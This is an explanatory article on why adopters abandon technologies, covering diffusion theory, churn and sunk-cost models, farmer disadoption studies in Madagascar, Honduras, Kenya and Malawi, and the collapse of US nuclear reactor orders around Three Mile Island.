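# Discontinuance and reversal of adopted technologies after failures

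## Why adopters stop, and how the stopping spreads

Discontinuance is the decision to stop using a technology after having adopted it. A farmer may go back to an older seed, an airline may retire a type of aircraft, a parliament may close the country's reactors, or a company may switch off the AI system that had been answering its customers. Researchers who study diffusion, the spread of new ideas and tools through a population, have written far more about adoption than about discontinuance. Jorissen (1969), in *Discontinuance of Innovations by Farmers in Minas Gerais, Brazil*, counted about eight studies of discontinuance among some 1,700 on diffusion.

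The abandonments that people remember usually follow a visible failure, or trigger, such as a crash, a poisoning or a leak. The trigger may have caused the abandonment, or it may have hastened an underlying decline in orders, use or profit that had already begun. The stop may be a suspension, which is temporary and has stated or implied conditions for resuming, or a phaseout, which is a planned end over a fixed period, usually set by law. Some technologies later come back into use, which is called re-adoption.

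### Reasons for stopping

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, defines discontinuance as "a decision to reject an innovation after having previously adopted it". He places it at the end of a longer process, in which a person hears of an innovation, forms an opinion of it, decides, puts it to use and then looks for confirmation that the decision was right. Bad news at this last stage produces dissonance, an uncomfortable mismatch between what the adopter now believes and what the adopter is doing. Quitting relieves it. So does ignoring the news, and Rogers observes that people who have laid out a lot of cash often seek only the information that supports their choice. (An accident on every front page is harder to ignore than a neighbour's complaint, which is one reason to expect a trigger to matter.)

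Replacement discontinuance means stopping because something better has come along, as when pocket calculators displaced slide rules. It is often partial. Rogers describes how a new antibiotic, which the researchers called gammanym, spread among a hundred Illinois doctors over about seventeen months. By the end 70 percent used it, but only 22 percent used it exclusively; the other users still prescribed the older drugs as well.

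Disenchantment discontinuance means stopping because the technology disappointed, whether or not a substitute exists. The innovation may not suit the adopter's circumstances, or the adopter may misuse something that would have worked for someone else. Rogers at one point includes products that a government agency declares unsafe, but he then discusses bans separately as forced discontinuance. The separate label is better because a user who loses a product to a ban may have been content with it. A supplier who withdraws a product also forces its users to stop.

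For his doctoral research in 1954, Rogers interviewed 148 Iowa farmers about the new agricultural chemicals. One had refused them all because, he said, they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields. Rogers classed him as a laggard, the field's term for the last people to adopt. American regulators later banned several such chemicals, including DDT, forcing farmers who used them to stop, and by 1983 Rogers thought the farmer had been proved right. Whether quitting a technology is a lapse depends on whether the technology was any good, which may take decades to find out, but early writers on discontinuance tended to treat it as a lapse by the quitter.

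Kielmeyer (2003), in *Discontinuance of Innovations*, proposed another kind, completion discontinuance, in which people stop because the innovation has done its job. He surveyed 299 users of a homeschooling product and found that six of 24 variables predicted what they did after adopting. One was the number of elementary-school-age children, as one would expect if some families outgrew the product. A count of former users therefore overstates how many were disappointed.

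The kind of discontinuance depends on the user's reasons, which researchers have not always asked for. Jorissen, for example, guessed at farmers' motives from the proportion of innovations they dropped, presuming that those who dropped a high proportion were disenchanted and those who dropped a low proportion were replacing old innovations with new ones.

### How many stop, and who they are

The rural sociologist Leuthold interviewed 400 Wisconsin farmers in 1962 about 14 farm innovations that had been available for several years. Rogers reports that in any given year, about as many farmers gave up an innovation as adopted it for the first time. Leuthold concluded that the rate of discontinuance mattered as much as the rate of adoption in determining how many farmers were using an innovation at a given time.

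Jorissen collects several other counts from the period, which vary around that one. In Rock County, Wisconsin, Johnson and van den Ban recorded 216 adoptions and 255 discontinuances of seven innovations between 1951 and 1956, so overall use fell. In a Mississippi county, Silverman and Bailey recorded 232 adoptions and 100 discontinuances over three years.

Rogers generalises that late adopters are more likely to stop using an innovation. Among 79 Ohio farmers, the earliest adopters dropped 14 percent of innovations, the middle groups 27 and 34 percent, and the laggards 40 percent. Jorissen, working from the same study, gives 49 percent for the laggards. One of them presumably miscopied the figure, but the share rises with later adoption either way. Rogers attributes this to late adopters having less schooling and money, so that they misapply an innovation or cannot afford to keep it going.

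The evidence that late adopters discontinue more often is limited. Mississippi farmers who used nine to eleven innovations in 1954 later dropped 0.4 on average, or 4 percent, while those who used only one or two dropped 0.8, or 53 percent. The farmers in between dropped about one each. Apart from the group with the most innovations, farmers abandoned roughly the same number each, and the late adopters' rate was high mostly because they had so few to begin with. Rogers also cites a study of 71 farmers in the Colombian village of Saucío in support, but in Jorissen's tabulation three-quarters of those who gave up a potato variety there came from the earlier groups of adopters. Those percentages would fit as few as eight people, so they are weak evidence either way. Leuthold's correlations between discontinuance and traits such as schooling or contact with county agricultural agents were also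 weak, at about −0.14 to −0.18, so each trait accounted for about 2 or 3 percent of the variation.

*Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services* (Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee, 1998) examined the question among computer users rather than farmers. It tested 11 hypotheses from diffusion theory with a field survey comparing people who kept using online services with those who quit. From the time they first adopted, the two groups had differed in who influenced them, how useful they thought the service was, how well it fitted their habits, how much they used it, and whether they used complementary products.

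Later adopters were more likely to leave out of disenchantment than for a replacement. Those who left disenchanted had relied more on advice from others and used the service less than those who left for something better. They did not need a dramatic failure to leave. The eventual quitters were lukewarm early on, but a survey like this cannot show whether light use led to quitting or early dislike caused both.

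### When people leave as well as join

A steady number of users can hide high turnover. InternetNews' *Study Finds High Churn Among Online Banking Customers* reports a 1999 estimate by the research firm Cyber Dialogue that 6.3 million Americans banked online, only 100,000 more than a year earlier, and that 3.1 million had tried it and quit. More than half of those who quit had found the service too complicated or the customer service poor.

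The simplest way to put joining and leaving together borrows from the mathematics of infection. Let N be the number of users and M the number of people who could conceivably use the technology. Users recruit non-users at a rate q, and recruitment slows as non-users run out. Each year a fraction d of the users quits. Then

dN/dt = qN(1 − N/M) − dN

where dN/dt on the left is the yearly change in N, and the last term is the exit rate d multiplied by N. Use stops changing when recruits and quitters balance. Setting the right-hand side to zero and dividing by N gives q(1 − N/M) = d, so the resting level is

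N = M(1 − d/q).

If q = 0.4 and a tenth of users quit each year (d = 0.1), use settles at 75 percent of M. If d is 0.3, it settles at 25 percent. Once d exceeds 0.4, quitters outnumber recruits at every level of use, and the technology dies out.

At the 75 percent level, recruits and quitters each come to 7.5 percent of M a year, which is close to Leuthold's result. An innovation that has been around for some years and has reached its ceiling should have equal numbers joining and leaving, so this balance is not evidence of collapse. The surplus of adoptions in Mississippi would fit innovations that were still spreading.

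A failure enters this model as a rise in d, and its effect depends on how long the rise lasts. Suppose d jumps from 0.1 to 0.3 for a single year, then returns to 0.1. Use drops from 75 percent of M to about 63 percent, then recovers to about 72 percent five years later. If the jump is permanent, use falls towards 25 percent and stays there. Even an exit rate high enough to end use eventually takes years to do so. With d stuck at 0.5, about 21 percent of M would still be using the technology after five years and about 10 percent after ten.

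The equation probably makes recovery after a brief scare too easy, because it returns every quitter to the pool of possible recruits at once, whereas only 35 percent of Cyber Dialogue's former online bankers were inclined to try again. If most quitters never return, M shrinks, and a scare permanently lowers the number of users. The equation also treats all users alike and leaves out what the technology cost them.

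### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money spent on a technology that the owner can't get back by giving it up. It makes the threshold for adopting a technology higher than the threshold for keeping it. Someone who does not yet own the technology should adopt only if the yearly benefit exceeds the yearly running cost plus the interest on the purchase price. Once someone has paid, it makes sense to continue as long as the benefit exceeds the running cost alone.

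Suppose a machine costs 100 to buy and 20 a year to run, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The entry threshold is 20 + 10 = 30 a year, and the exit threshold is 20. At a yearly benefit of 25, a firm that owns the machine keeps it, but an identical firm without one does not buy it. Which firms use the machine therefore depends on past events as well as its current value.

If a failure adds 5 to the yearly cost, for example through insurance or inspections, the threshold for buying rises to 35 and the threshold for staying rises to 25. Firms with a benefit between 30 and 35 would have bought before but no longer do, while existing users with a benefit above 25 stay. New orders can therefore stop while nearly every existing user continues, a pattern relevant to American reactor orders and Three Mile Island.

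| | Newcomer adopts above | Existing user quits below |
|---|---|---|
| Outlay 100, before the failure | 30 | 20 |
| Outlay 100, after the failure | 35 | 25 |
| Outlay 5, before the failure | 20.5 | 20 |
| Outlay 5, after the failure | 25.5 | 25 |

There is a further consequence, and it helps to separate triggers from underlying declines. Everyone who bought sensibly in the first place expected a benefit of at least 30. If their benefits have held up, an extra cost of 5 pushes out none of them; it would take an extra 10 to dislodge even the most marginal. So when many owners of expensive equipment quit soon after an accident, either the accident raised their costs enormously or their benefits had already slipped into the twenties before it happened. (Or a government ordered them out, in which case their own sums hardly matter.)

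The example assumes that the equipment lasts forever and has no resale value. If the owner could sell it for 60, keeping it would mean losing 6 a year in interest, so the exit threshold would rise to 26. If closing down costs money, for example because the ground is contaminated, the exit threshold falls below the running cost. Uncertainty further widens the gap between the entry and exit thresholds, because potential buyers and owners considering closure both gain by waiting for more information.

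When the initial outlay is small, the thresholds for adopting and for staying are almost the same. Software that a firm rents by the month might cost 5 to set up, which puts the thresholds at 20.5 and 20. The same failure raises them to 25.5 and 25, so every user with a benefit between 20.5 and 25 leaves just as new customers stop arriving. Returning once the problem is fixed also costs little. We would therefore expect users of rented technology to leave and return quickly, whereas with heavy equipment we would expect new orders to stop while existing owners continue to use what they have for a long time.

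Vrain, Wilson and Andrews (2022), in *The discontinuance of low carbon digital products and services*, surveyed the same 995 British consumers in 2019 and 2020 about 16 innovations, including smart heating controls, electric bicycles, car clubs and apps for surplus food. People gave up services more readily than products. The researchers had predicted this, partly because pay-per-use services carry lower sunk costs. People were also more likely to quit when an innovation performed worse than they had expected or when their finances worsened. Covid-19 made no significant difference, although the second survey took place during the pandemic. *Rejection of innovations*, by the same researchers, reports that 168 respondents had stopped using the innovation they were asked about, 182 had kept it and 22 had newly adopted it. The researchers assigned people to innovations, so these figures are not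 rates for the British population.

Sunk costs include time and effort as well as money, as Vrain and colleagues point out, so a firm that rents its software by the month may still have invested heavily in it by spending a year retraining staff and rebuilding procedures. Many owners also want to get their money's worth and continue past the point at which they should have quit, even though a calculating owner would ignore the purchase price.

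### How one exit prompts others

Users also watch one another when deciding whether to use a technology, which can make its popularity much less stable than it looks.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe the extreme case, an informational cascade, in which someone who has seen what earlier people did does best to copy them regardless of his or her own information. For example, suppose a technology is as likely to be good as bad, and each person has a private hunch about it that is right 70 percent of the time. People choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices but not the hunches behind them. The first person follows her hunch. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice and otherwise tosses a coin, because the evidence is then evenly balanced.

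Suppose the first two people to consider a technology both adopt it, and the third has a bad hunch about it. The first adopter must have had a good hunch and the second probably did, so even counting the third person's own hunch, there is still a 57 percent chance that the technology is good. She therefore adopts it against her own hunch. Anyone watching knows that she would have adopted regardless, and learns nothing from her choice. The fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is the thousandth, so a thousand people end up using the technology on the basis of two hunches.

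That is why Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that mass behaviour can be fragile. If one unfavourable finding is published, even one no more reliable than a single hunch, the next person with a bad hunch puts the chance that the technology is good at 36 percent and refuses it. A little public news can undo a convention that looked universal, because the convention was based on little information.

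Quitting can cascade in the same way, with each departure making the next user wonder what the others know. Current users, unlike newcomers, have their own experience to go on, so a farmer who has watched a seed do well for ten seasons should not be easily swayed when others quit. Ten years without an accident, however, give an operator almost no information about a risk that comes up once in a thousand years. Cascades of quitting therefore seem more likely when users fear a rare catastrophe than when they doubt everyday performance, which they can judge for themselves.

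The organisational sociologist Henrich Greve argues in *Jumping Ship* (1995) that abandoning a strategy is contagious. Nobody knows how well the current strategy or its alternatives will do, so managers look to other organisations for clues, especially those they can observe easily. A decision to quit in one city can therefore spread to another through a company with branches in both. Greve studied radio stations that were dropping a format and found that abandonment did spread through each station's reference group, the set of organisations its managers compared themselves with. According to a summary on the website Business Psychology, the format was Easy Listening, the years were 1984 to 1993, and a station was 14 times likelier to drop the format once a sister station had done so, and 1,800 times likelier after certain other contacts had. The second figure looks like a misreading of a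 coefficient, and it would be unwise to rely on either.

Stations may also act together without imitating each other, either because they share an owner and head office tells them to, or because they are in similar markets and react to the same advertisers. Falling audiences are a weaker explanation here, because a column from the radio consultancy Edison Research (2007) names Easy Listening in 1989 as a format that cities lost as much because of sales or operators' predictions as because of any shortage of listeners.

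Studies of individuals point in a similar direction and have the same weakness. Kielmeyer found that what a home-schooling family's contacts did with the product and what they thought of it both helped predict whether the family kept it. In Vrain and colleagues' survey of British consumers, quitters had fewer ties to other users and heard fewer good things about the innovation from people around them. But friends tend to resemble each other, and two home-schooling families may both stop because their children reach the same age in the same year, without either influencing the other.

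## Farmers who give up improved seed, fertilizer and conservation practices

Researchers have to follow the same users for several years to tell whether people who quit a technology were copying each other or responding to the same circumstances, and whether they quit for good or only paused. They have done this with farmers more often than with most other groups, so the best counts of people giving up a technology come from farms. Agricultural economists call this disadoption. Much of their evidence comes from poorer countries, where governments and charities have promoted improved seed, fertilizer and soil conservation for decades, and where many farmers have tried these things and stopped without a crash or scandal prompting them.

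### Intensified rice in Madagascar

The System of Rice Intensification is a set of growing methods that Henri de Laulanié, a French missionary priest, put together in Madagascar in the 1980s. Farmers transplant single seedlings early, space them widely, weed often, and periodically let the fields dry out so that air reaches the roots. They need no new seed or chemicals. Three studies in different parts of the country found average yields of 6.2 to 6.8 tonnes a hectare, compared with 2.0 to 3.4 tonnes with traditional methods.

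Moser and Barrett (2003), in *The Complex Dynamics of Smallholder Technology Adoption*, studied five villages where a local organisation had been teaching the method. In 2000 they listed every household, then interviewed 317 of them and asked how much land each had put under the method in every year since 1993. Recall is less reliable than repeated visits, but these families seldom buy or sell rice land, and the researchers could check who had adopted against the organisation's files. A quarter of households had tried the method and only 15 percent still used it, so 40 percent of those who tried it had given it up. That share ranged from 19 percent in one village to 100 percent in another.

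The yields cannot explain why farmers gave up the method, so Moser and Barrett looked at when the work has to be done and when it brings in money. The method takes an estimated 19 to 54 percent more labour, most of it weeding. Many Malagasy families sell some rice at harvest to raise cash, run out of rice months later, and buy it back at a higher price. To pay for it, they work for day wages in other people's fields in the season when their own fields need them. An hour of work on intensified rice may well earn more than an hour of wage labour, but the family has to eat before the harvest comes in. The estimates support this explanation for adoption, since they show that a shortage of cash in the growing season kept poorer farmers from taking up the method.

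Some farmers also told the researchers that they had tried the method to please the extension agent, an adviser who visits villages to teach new techniques and is a figure of authority in rural Madagascar. A farmer who plants a small corner to be polite will drop the method once the agent stops coming, so the 40 percent probably includes people who never seriously adopted it.

Others may have quit because they had only partly learned the method. In Bangladesh, Barrett, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence on Adoption and Impact of the System of Rice*, randomly varied how intensively they trained farmers in it. More training made farmers more likely to adopt the method and less likely to drop it.

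### Velvetbean in Honduras

Farmers in Atlántida, a department on the north coast of Honduras, began rotating maize with velvetbean, a climbing legume, in the early 1970s, after learning the system from Guatemalan immigrants. They sowed maize through the mulch that the beans left, which saved labour, raised yields and protected the soil. The system spread from farmer to farmer with little help from advisers or charities, so politeness toward them cannot explain its adoption. By 1992 more than 60 percent of the department's farmers used it. A survey of hillside farmers, *Uso y difusión del frijol de abono (Mucuna deeringiana) en las laderas* (1994), found that 66 percent sowed most of their dry-season maize this way.

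Neill and Lee (1999) report in *Explaining The Adoption And Disadoption Of Sustainable Agriculture* that use of the system had begun to fall sharply by the late 1990s. They modelled the decisions to adopt and abandon it separately. Farmers were more likely to abandon the system if they were older, earned income from sources other than maize, had access to a road, or had fields infested with *Rottboellia cochinchinensis*, an aggressive weed. Those who concentrated on maize, had more experience with the system, reseeded the beans every year, or also grew high-value crops tended to keep it.

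The weed came closest to being a trigger, but a road and outside income also drew people away from velvetbean, presumably by making other uses of a family's land and time more attractive. In *Seasonal nitrogen dynamics and long term changes in soil properties*, a doctoral thesis on the same hillsides, Triomphe (1996) had already observed that the rotation earned relatively little. He thought farmers would gradually abandon it unless they could raise yields, feed the beans to animals, or produce a wider range of goods. The underlying problem was that the system had become less valuable compared with a family's other options. Neill and Lee concluded that farmers who teach other farmers should spend less effort on spreading the system and more on explaining how it works.

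### Why switching out can be the right choice

A 40 percent disadoption rate is not necessarily a failure, because some farmers who stopped may not have gained by continuing. The economist Tavneet Suri has raised this possibility. Her paper *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2009) uses a survey that followed just over 1,200 households, representative of Kenya's maize-growing areas, between 1997 and 2004. Total use of hybrid maize barely changed over the period, but 30 percent of households started or stopped using it between the surveys of 1997, 2000 and 2004.

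Hybrid maize yields well for one generation. Seed saved from the harvest has little advantage over ordinary maize, so a farmer has to buy it, usually with fertilizer, every season. In simplified form, Suri's farmer plants hybrid when

G > A + S,

where G is the extra maize that hybrid yields on that farm, S is the extra price of the seed and fertilizer, and A is the cost of getting hold of them, which includes the journey to a seller. All three are measured in the same unit, such as bags of maize per acre. G differs from farm to farm and stays much the same from year to year. A differs between farms too, but it also moves about, because a shop may run out or a trader may start calling at the village.

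Suppose S is 2 bags for everyone. A farmer near a market town gains 6 bags from hybrid and access costs her 1 bag, so she plants it every year. Another farmer gains only 3 bags, so he breaks even when access costs 1 bag. In a year when the local shop has no seed and access costs 2 bags, he would lose a bag by planting hybrid, so he goes back to ordinary maize. When a trader comes by and access costs half a bag, he returns to hybrid and nets half a bag. He loses almost nothing by switching back and forth. A third farmer, in a remote valley, has the land that responds best to hybrid and would gain 9 bags, but she never plants it because getting the inputs home would cost her 8.

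Suri estimated that hybrid seed had an average return of about 60 percent before subtracting the cost of access. A small group of farmers who lived far from sellers of seed and fertilizer did not use it, although their estimated return was about 150 percent. A larger group had lower but still high returns and planted hybrid seed in every survey. Farmers who switched in and out of hybrid seed had net returns of about zero.

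Suri estimated what each farmer would have harvested with the other kind of seed. She split a farmer's productivity into a part that raises the yield of any maize, such as skill, and a part that favours one kind of seed over the other. Only the second part affects which seed the farmer chooses. A skilled farmer on good soil may gain little from hybrid seed because her ordinary maize already does well. The method depends on households that switched, because only their farms have yields for both kinds of seed.

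Suri's account also explains why some estimates of the return to hybrid maize conflict. Comparing hybrid users with non-users suggests a return of 50 to 100 percent, while comparing each household with itself in other years suggests a return close to zero. The second comparison depends entirely on households that switched, which in Suri's account have nothing to gain from hybrids. Judging hybrid maize by the households that dropped it would therefore wrongly suggest that it does not work.

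The argument depends on farmers knowing what hybrid seed would do for them, which is reasonable here because nine households in ten had grown it at some time and the average first use was 19 years earlier. It also depends on farmers being indifferent to risk, which is harder to believe of people who eat what they grow. Another weakness concerns the remote farmers. Yields show how much they would gain, but the claim that access costs them more than that relies on their distance from sellers. Suri (2011) kept the same explanation in the version published in *Econometrica*.

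The pattern seen across farms also holds across fields. *Disadoption, Substitutability, and Complementarity of Agricultural Technologies*, a study using plot-level data, found that farmers were less likely to drop fertilizer and improved seed on flat plots, on black or brown soil, near the house, near an extension centre, and where they had water. Farmers who also used manure or protected the soil from erosion were less likely to drop them too. A farmer can therefore be right to give up fertilizer on a steep, distant field while keeping it near the house, and a survey that asks one question per household will miss this difference.

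Farmers buy seed and fertilizer each season, so they have almost no sunk cost in them. A small rise in price or fall in supply therefore leads those who barely benefit from them to stop, and a small change back leads them to start again.

### When stopping is a mistake

In *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2010) found just as much starting and stopping of fertilizer use in western Kenya, and thought that much of it cost farmers money. In earlier trials on farmers' own land, applying half a teaspoon of fertilizer to each knee-high maize plant earned 52 to 85 percent a year after the cost of the extra labour. Yet only 40 percent of farmers in the sample had ever used fertilizer, and 29 percent had used it in either of the two seasons before the study.

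Asked why, 79 percent of farmers said that they did not have enough money, and fewer than 2 percent said that fertilizer was unprofitable. But a shortage of cash can hardly be the full explanation, because shops sell fertilizer by the kilo and farmers have money just after the harvest. A farmer who bought a little each season and spent the proceeds on more fertilizer could eventually treat the whole field.

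Duflo and colleagues suggest instead that farmers procrastinate over buying fertilizer. At harvest a farmer intends to use it but sees no reason to make the trip to the shop months early. By the time the maize needs it, he or she has spent the money on something else. Among farmers who had taken part in a demonstration, 97.7 percent said they would use fertilizer the following season, but 36.4 percent did. Almost everyone who bought fertilizer bought it just before applying it.

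They tested the idea with a randomised experiment among parents at sixteen schools in Busia district. Field officers visited some farmers straight after the harvest and sold them vouchers for fertilizer at full price, with free delivery later. In the first season this raised use by 11 to 14 percentage points, from about 24 percent. The next season, with a new group, it raised use by 16 to 18 points. Offering free delivery only when the crop needed fertilizer raised use by 9 to 10 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Halving the price then raised use about as much as free delivery at harvest.

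The comparison between early and late free delivery is suggestive, but a difference that large would turn up by chance about 8 percent of the time even if timing had no effect. Another group chose in advance when the officer should come, and 44 percent asked for a visit right after the harvest. Farmers who expected to be patient would have asked for a late visit and used the money in the meantime, so these farmers seem to have been guarding against their own later impatience. However, the model predicted that 35 percent of the group that chose its visit time would use fertilizer, and 47 percent did.

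When the offer ended, use fell back to the level of the comparison group. If farmers had lacked knowledge or capital, a season of better harvests should have given them some of each, and at least a few should have continued.

The model can also show how much quitting this behaviour produces. Let a be the share of farmers who are always patient, w the share who waver, and p the chance that a waverer is patient at any given moment. A waverer left alone must be patient twice, at harvest and again when the fertilizer is due; a waverer who can buy at harvest must be patient only once. The observed rates of use then give three equations:

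a + wp² = 0.24 (use in an ordinary season)

a + wp = 0.40 (use with the harvest offer)

a + wp⁶ = 0.14 (use in all three seasons)

The solution is roughly a = 0.14, w = 0.69 and p = 0.38, so about 14 percent of farmers are steady users, 69 percent are waverers and 17 percent never use fertilizer. A waverer uses it with probability 0.38², or about one season in seven. Of every 24 users in an ordinary season, 14 are steady and 10 are waverers, and between eight and nine of those waverers will not use it the next season. More than a third of one season's users therefore drop out by the next, and about as many others take their place, although nobody has changed their opinion of fertilizer. The model fits well where it can be checked. It predicts that 60 percent of farmers will use no fertilizer in three seasons, and 57 percent of the comparison farmers used none.

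This account can be reconciled with Suri's because the returns depend heavily on what the farmer uses. The Kenyan agriculture ministry recommended hybrid seed with fertilizer both at planting and later, and trials on farmers' own plots found low or even negative returns to that package. Raising the dose from half a teaspoon to a full teaspoon of fertilizer per plant also lost money, since the extra fertilizer cost $20.46 an acre and added maize worth $11.61. A farmer who tries the official package and drops it is therefore acting sensibly, but one who stops using the half teaspoon gives up about $10 to $16 a season, on a maize income of about $89. Duflo and colleagues also acknowledge that the 17 percent of farmers they call impatient may simply have land that does not suit fertilizer.

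### Lost subsidies, bad seasons and projects that end

A government can lead many marginal farmers to start or stop using fertilizer at once by changing its price. Malawi removed its fertilizer subsidies, and a famine followed. The government then brought back a subsidy covering two-thirds of the price, and a farm boom followed, which the economist Jeffrey Sachs and others credited to the subsidy. In this case the visible failure came from doing without fertilizer, and the move away from it was reversed. The sequence of events does not show how much of the boom was due to the subsidy and how much to the weather. Subsidies also do not reach everyone. *A meta-analysis of the adoption of agricultural technology in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Arslan, Floress and colleagues, 2022) pooled 164 studies and found that wealth still predicted who used fertilizer, despite long-running subsidies in most of the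 countries.

Fertilizer makes a bad season more costly, because a farmer who has paid for it loses that money too if the rains fail. Maize yields in Kenya fell sharply around 1997 and 1998 because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disturbs rainfall across the tropics. According to Suri, farmers kept planting the same acreage of maize, and total use of hybrid seed stayed stable. The 1998 survey covered only about half the households and the next was in 2000, so a one-season dip in hybrid use could have gone unnoticed, but a lasting decline could not.

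Poor-quality seed or fertilizer could also lead farmers to give up these inputs, and those who felt cheated would have good reason not to return. But in the western Kenya interviews, farmers rarely called fertilizer unsuitable for their soil or too risky, which is evidence against poor quality as a main cause. A separate problem was that Kenyan seed had largely stopped improving. One hybrid of the period yielded only 1 percent more than the variety it followed, and in Suri's surveys about 70 percent of plots were planted with a hybrid released in 1986. Farmers who had given up improved seed for good reasons therefore lost little by not trying the newer hybrids.

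Farming practices that take years to show benefits are more vulnerable to the end of a project than improved seed is. Conservation agriculture means disturbing the soil as little as possible, keeping it covered, and growing different crops together or in rotation. Chinseu, Stringer and Dougill (2019), in *An Empirically Derived Conceptual Framework to Assess Dis-Adoption of Conservation Agriculture*, studied why farmers in two districts of Malawi had dropped it, using 300 questionnaires, interviews with officials and eight focus groups. They attributed much of the disadoption to the promoters of conservation agriculture. Projects were short, but the benefits built up slowly. One government department taught farmers not to plough, while another in the same ministry hired out tractors with ploughs. The researchers deliberately chose farmers with at least two years' experience, so the sample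 cannot give a rate of disadoption. Malawi also officially counts farmers as adopters only after two years, so those who give up after one season count as neither adopters nor disadopters.

For *Beyond adoption*, Richter and Fasse (2025) returned in 2024 to three villages in Kilosa District, Tanzania, where a research project had introduced rainwater harvesting, kitchen gardens and improved cooking stoves. They interviewed 15 local informants and held discussions with 19 farming households, as part of a panel survey that has covered 820 households since 2012. Farmers said they gave up the innovations because of a lack of time, labour and money, a poor fit with local conditions, environmental shocks and a lack of follow-up. Some had dropped innovations they still considered useful because these clashed with custom or other people's opinions, particularly once outside support had ended. The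 findings are preliminary, and discussions with 19 selected households cannot show how common each reason is.

### Counting quitters as if they had never adopted

Many adoption studies compare users of a technology with non-users, a group that includes both farmers who never tried it and farmers who tried it and gave it up. *The adoption non-adoption dichotomy*, a study of improved chicken breeds in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Tanzania, used nationally representative data and treated never adopting, giving up and still using as three separate outcomes. It found that farmers who had given up the improved birds differed from those who had never kept them, so grouping the two together is misleading. Giving up was linked to, among other things, training, access to markets and finance, use of complementary inputs, farm size, and the education and sex of the household head.

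A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 100 farmers live near a road and 100 live far from one. Near the road, 60 try the new chickens and 30 of them later give them up. Far from the road, 30 try the chickens and none give them up.

| | Tried | Gave up | Still use | Do not use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a road | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Far from a road | 30 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The road doubled the number who tried the chickens and accounted for every case of quitting. A study comparing only users with non-users would find 30 users and 70 non-users in both places and wrongly conclude that roads make no difference. Farmers near the road need someone to find out what went wrong after the birds arrived, while those far from it need someone to supply the birds. An agency that read only the last two columns might send more salespeople to both places.

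Mistaking former users for people who never adopted is a larger error with older technologies. Only about a tenth of the Kenyan households in Suri's survey had never planted hybrid maize, so many of those not growing it in a given season were former users, and telling them about its merits would not have helped. In the Madagascan villages, 75 percent had never tried intensified rice and 10 percent had tried it and stopped. Moser and Barrett avoided the problem by sampling current users, former users and households that had never tried the method as separate groups.

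### How often farmers come back

Former users of bought inputs often return. In Suri's survey, total use of hybrid seed hardly changed, so about as many households must have taken it up as gave it up. Nine in ten households had grown hybrid before, so most of those taking it up were probably returning to it. Her count of households that switched into or out of hybrid is too low. When she added a survey from 2002, the share that had switched at some point rose from 30 to 39 percent, because households that used hybrid in 2000 and 2004 but not in 2002 had looked like steady users.

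In western Kenya, 57 percent of the comparison farmers used no fertilizer in three seasons, and about 14 percent used it in all three. The other 29 percent, about two-thirds of all who used fertilizer, used it in only one or two seasons. In the model, a wavering farmer who has just stopped has a 37 percent chance of using fertilizer again within three seasons. Farmers in Ethiopia switch in and out of fertilizer use in much the same way, according to work by Dercon and Christiaensen that Suri cites.

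The studies do not measure the same thing, so their figures do not rank the technologies by how badly they failed.

| Study | Technology and place | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser and Barrett | Intensified rice, Madagascar | 1993–2000 | 40% of those who had tried it no longer used it |
| Neill and Lee | Velvetbean with maize, Honduras | 1992 to the late 1990s | Use fell sharply from over 60% of farmers |
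| Suri | Hybrid maize, Kenya | 1997–2004 | 30% of all households switched in or out |
| Duflo and colleagues | Fertilizer, western Kenya | Three seasons, 2004–2005 | 29% of farmers used it in some seasons only |

The 40 percent in Madagascar is a share of the farmers who had tried the method, measured at a single moment, and some of those who had stopped may have gone back to it later. The Kenyan percentages are shares of all farmers and count both leaving and returning. None of these figures shows how many farmers had stopped for good, and finding out would take many more years of visits.

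Farmers find it harder to return to a practice than to a purchased input. A Kenyan farmer who skips a year of hybrid seed can buy a bag the next season and be back where he was. A farmer who ploughs up a field after several years of conservation agriculture has to build up the benefits from scratch, and may by then have no project to help. Velvetbean growers who have sold up or turned to other work face similar difficulty. The decline in these practices can therefore last even without a dramatic cause.

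## American nuclear power orders and Three Mile Island

American electric utilities' orders for nuclear reactors collapsed four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Utilities stopped ordering reactors at about the time of the accident, and many people believe that it ended reactor building in the United States. The accident mattered more for reactors that utilities were already building, although its effect on them is hard to measure.

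A pump failed at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 reactor. Faulty equipment and operators' mistakes then deprived the core of cooling water, and part of the core melted. A small amount of radioactive gas and iodine escaped. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, report that people in the nearby Harrisburg area received an average of 1.7 millirem of radiation, less than they would normally get from natural sources in two days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, found no injuries or ill effects. Thousands of people nonetheless left their homes, according to *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published in Time the following year. Unit 2 never ran again, although the undamaged Unit 1 later did.

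### What utilities ordered and cancelled

The fullest count of cancelled reactor orders is in *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. It counts a cancellation when a utility orders a reactor with its steam equipment and later decides not to finish the plant. It does not count plants that were only announced, or applications for construction permits, which cost $125,000 and did not commit the utility to anything. Cancelling an order is not strictly discontinuance, since the utility has never used the reactor, but it reverses a decision to adopt, sometimes after the utility has spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

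| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Orders still standing, including running reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 | 131 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 162 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | 203 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | 224 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 215 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 217 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 211 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | 199 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | 191 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | 175 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | 169 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 151 |

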